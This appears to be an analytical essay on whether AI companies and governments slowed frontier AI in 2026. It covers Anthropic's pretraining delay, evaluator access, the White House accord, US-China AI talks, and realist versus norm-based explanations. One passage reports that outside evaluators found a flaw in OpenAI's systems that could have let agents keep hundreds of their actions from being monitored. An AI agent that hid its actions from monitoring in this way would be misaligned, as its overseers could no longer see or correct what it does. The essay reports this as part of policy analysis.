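Anthropic's delay in November is the best evidence that a company will slow down without being forced to by an incident of its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei also proposed a law based on five principles, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

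Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident, and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety work was not good enough by January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company used the time to move staff into security and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. But the delay was still connected to the summer's incidents, since Amodei had given the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down.

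*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the CEO's claim that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is reasonable, because if AI capability doubles every four months, a rival that kept going would improve by about 27 per cent in six weeks. But Anthropic paused only some of its work. It released two new models on 9 November and could continue improving others.

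Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, because nobody outside saw the original schedule. But Anthropic had also disclosed the delay in its October share prospectus as a risk to investors, and it could face legal penalties for lying there, so the delay is probably real. Anthropic's share price rose on the day of Amodei's essay, which suggests that investors did not consider the delay costly, though the rise may have had other causes.

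Anthropic may have lost more by holding back a finished model. Amodei wrote in October that the company had withheld its model Mythos from general release from February to June, and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Most of this happened before the July incidents, which suggests that the company was already willing to lose some business for safety, although we again have only its own account of how much.

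Amodei also announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. He wants a law to require 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of models will come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra "year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the danger. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because older models could continue the research during the waits.

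METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At double speed, a lab would have to pause work half the time to return to its old pace.

Amodei says that a full pause would be "infeasible and undesirable". These are different objections. If a pause is only infeasible, because China would carry on, an agreement that China could be trusted to keep would solve the problem. If it is undesirable even when everyone stops, the agreement would be a mistake. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everybody.

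### Did the promise of outside evaluators hold?

The clearest effect of Amodei's appeal is OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, which Altman made in direct reply. The promise goes beyond stating agreement, because evaluators can publish embarrassing findings. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. They did the review earlier in the year, so it shows what such access can reveal but not how well the September promise is working.

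Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and practices. Mowshowitz thinks neither company has delivered everything it promised, because full access would expose trade secrets. Rivals would most want reassurance about what the companies are withholding.

Amodei believes that companies copy each other's good practices partly because they compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This would be a moral appeal that works through the labour market. But his evidence is his own experience, and Mowshowitz notes that candidates may praise Anthropic's practices because they want to fit in.

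### What governments have agreed to

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. He had rejected new guardrails only two weeks earlier. A realist would say that he agreed to the accord because it left him and the companies free to do as they liked.

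Agreements between the United States and China have been similarly undemanding. In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was known to be planning to give AI that control, and they did not agree on a way to verify compliance.

Trump and Xi went a little further when they met in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for alerting each other to incidents. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers that name for AI, while the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it an "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear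 which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange could be useful, since a government that helps its rival test AI also protects itself from the rival's accidents.

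Afterwards, Bessent announced an agreement on military AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". China's official news agency reported only a more general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also mentions an agreement on guardrails, but this financial news site is a weak source for a diplomatic commitment.

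A rule that requires a person to be "involved" in approving targets could leave military practice unchanged if it doesn't also require enough time to think. American planners selected targets in Iran so quickly that one officer approving all of them would have had less than a minute and a half for each.

The rivalry over chips continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced new restrictions to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures. On the day he met Xi, Trump said at the summit of Pacific countries that AI had "some bad elements" and needed care, but that he would not allow "globalist regulation" or anything else to stifle it (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates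 'AI For All'*, 2026). Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

### Two readings of the record

Realists and people who give norms more credit can both explain much of this.

| | Realist reading | Reading based on norms |
|---|---|---|
| **Labs paused after incidents** | Their own systems threatened their business | Years of warnings had taught people to take incidents seriously |
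| **Rival executives endorsed a slowdown** | Endorsements are cheap, and the leaders would keep their lead | People increasingly expect a responsible lab to be cautious |
| **OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators** | It hoped to avoid stricter regulation | It did not want to seem less responsible |
| **Washington and Beijing agreed to talk** | Talking protects both from accidents and costs neither any power | Rules often begin with the easiest cases |

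The realist reading fits what governments have done better than what companies have done. It does not easily explain Anthropic's decisions to hold back Mythos and delay its next model, which gave competitors a chance to catch up. A realist could reply that a reputation for safety is good for business, but Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could cost it revenue. Still, these decisions are weaker evidence against realism than they first seem, because firms, unlike states, are subject to a higher authority.

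Trump's chip policy is also hard for realists to explain. He has put off tougher limits on chips and suggested that China could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that whoever wins AI wins. But trade is the obvious alternative explanation, so the policy does not support the case for norms.

Requests to slow AI became weaker as the people making them became more powerful, and people who credit norms have to explain why. Scientists and public figures signed letters asking for a pause in 2023 and a ban in 2025. In 2026, the executives and researchers who could slow AI asked for better tools, outside evaluators and a gentler pace. If a norm had been taking hold, they should have made more demanding commitments. Norms also don't easily explain why Anthropic raised $81 billion in November, which The Week's summary of a New York Times article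 says it will use to buy computing power and reach self-improving AI before its rivals.

New evidence of danger is a simpler explanation for some of the change. Amodei says he came to support a slowdown because of what AI systems had recently done, and such evidence can also make people with no interest in norms more cautious. In the stag-hunt models, a higher estimate of the risk is enough to make restraint rational. On this account, companies acted because of the incidents, but the appeals influenced what they did, since OpenAI would not have got the idea of letting outside evaluators into its laboratories from an accident alone.
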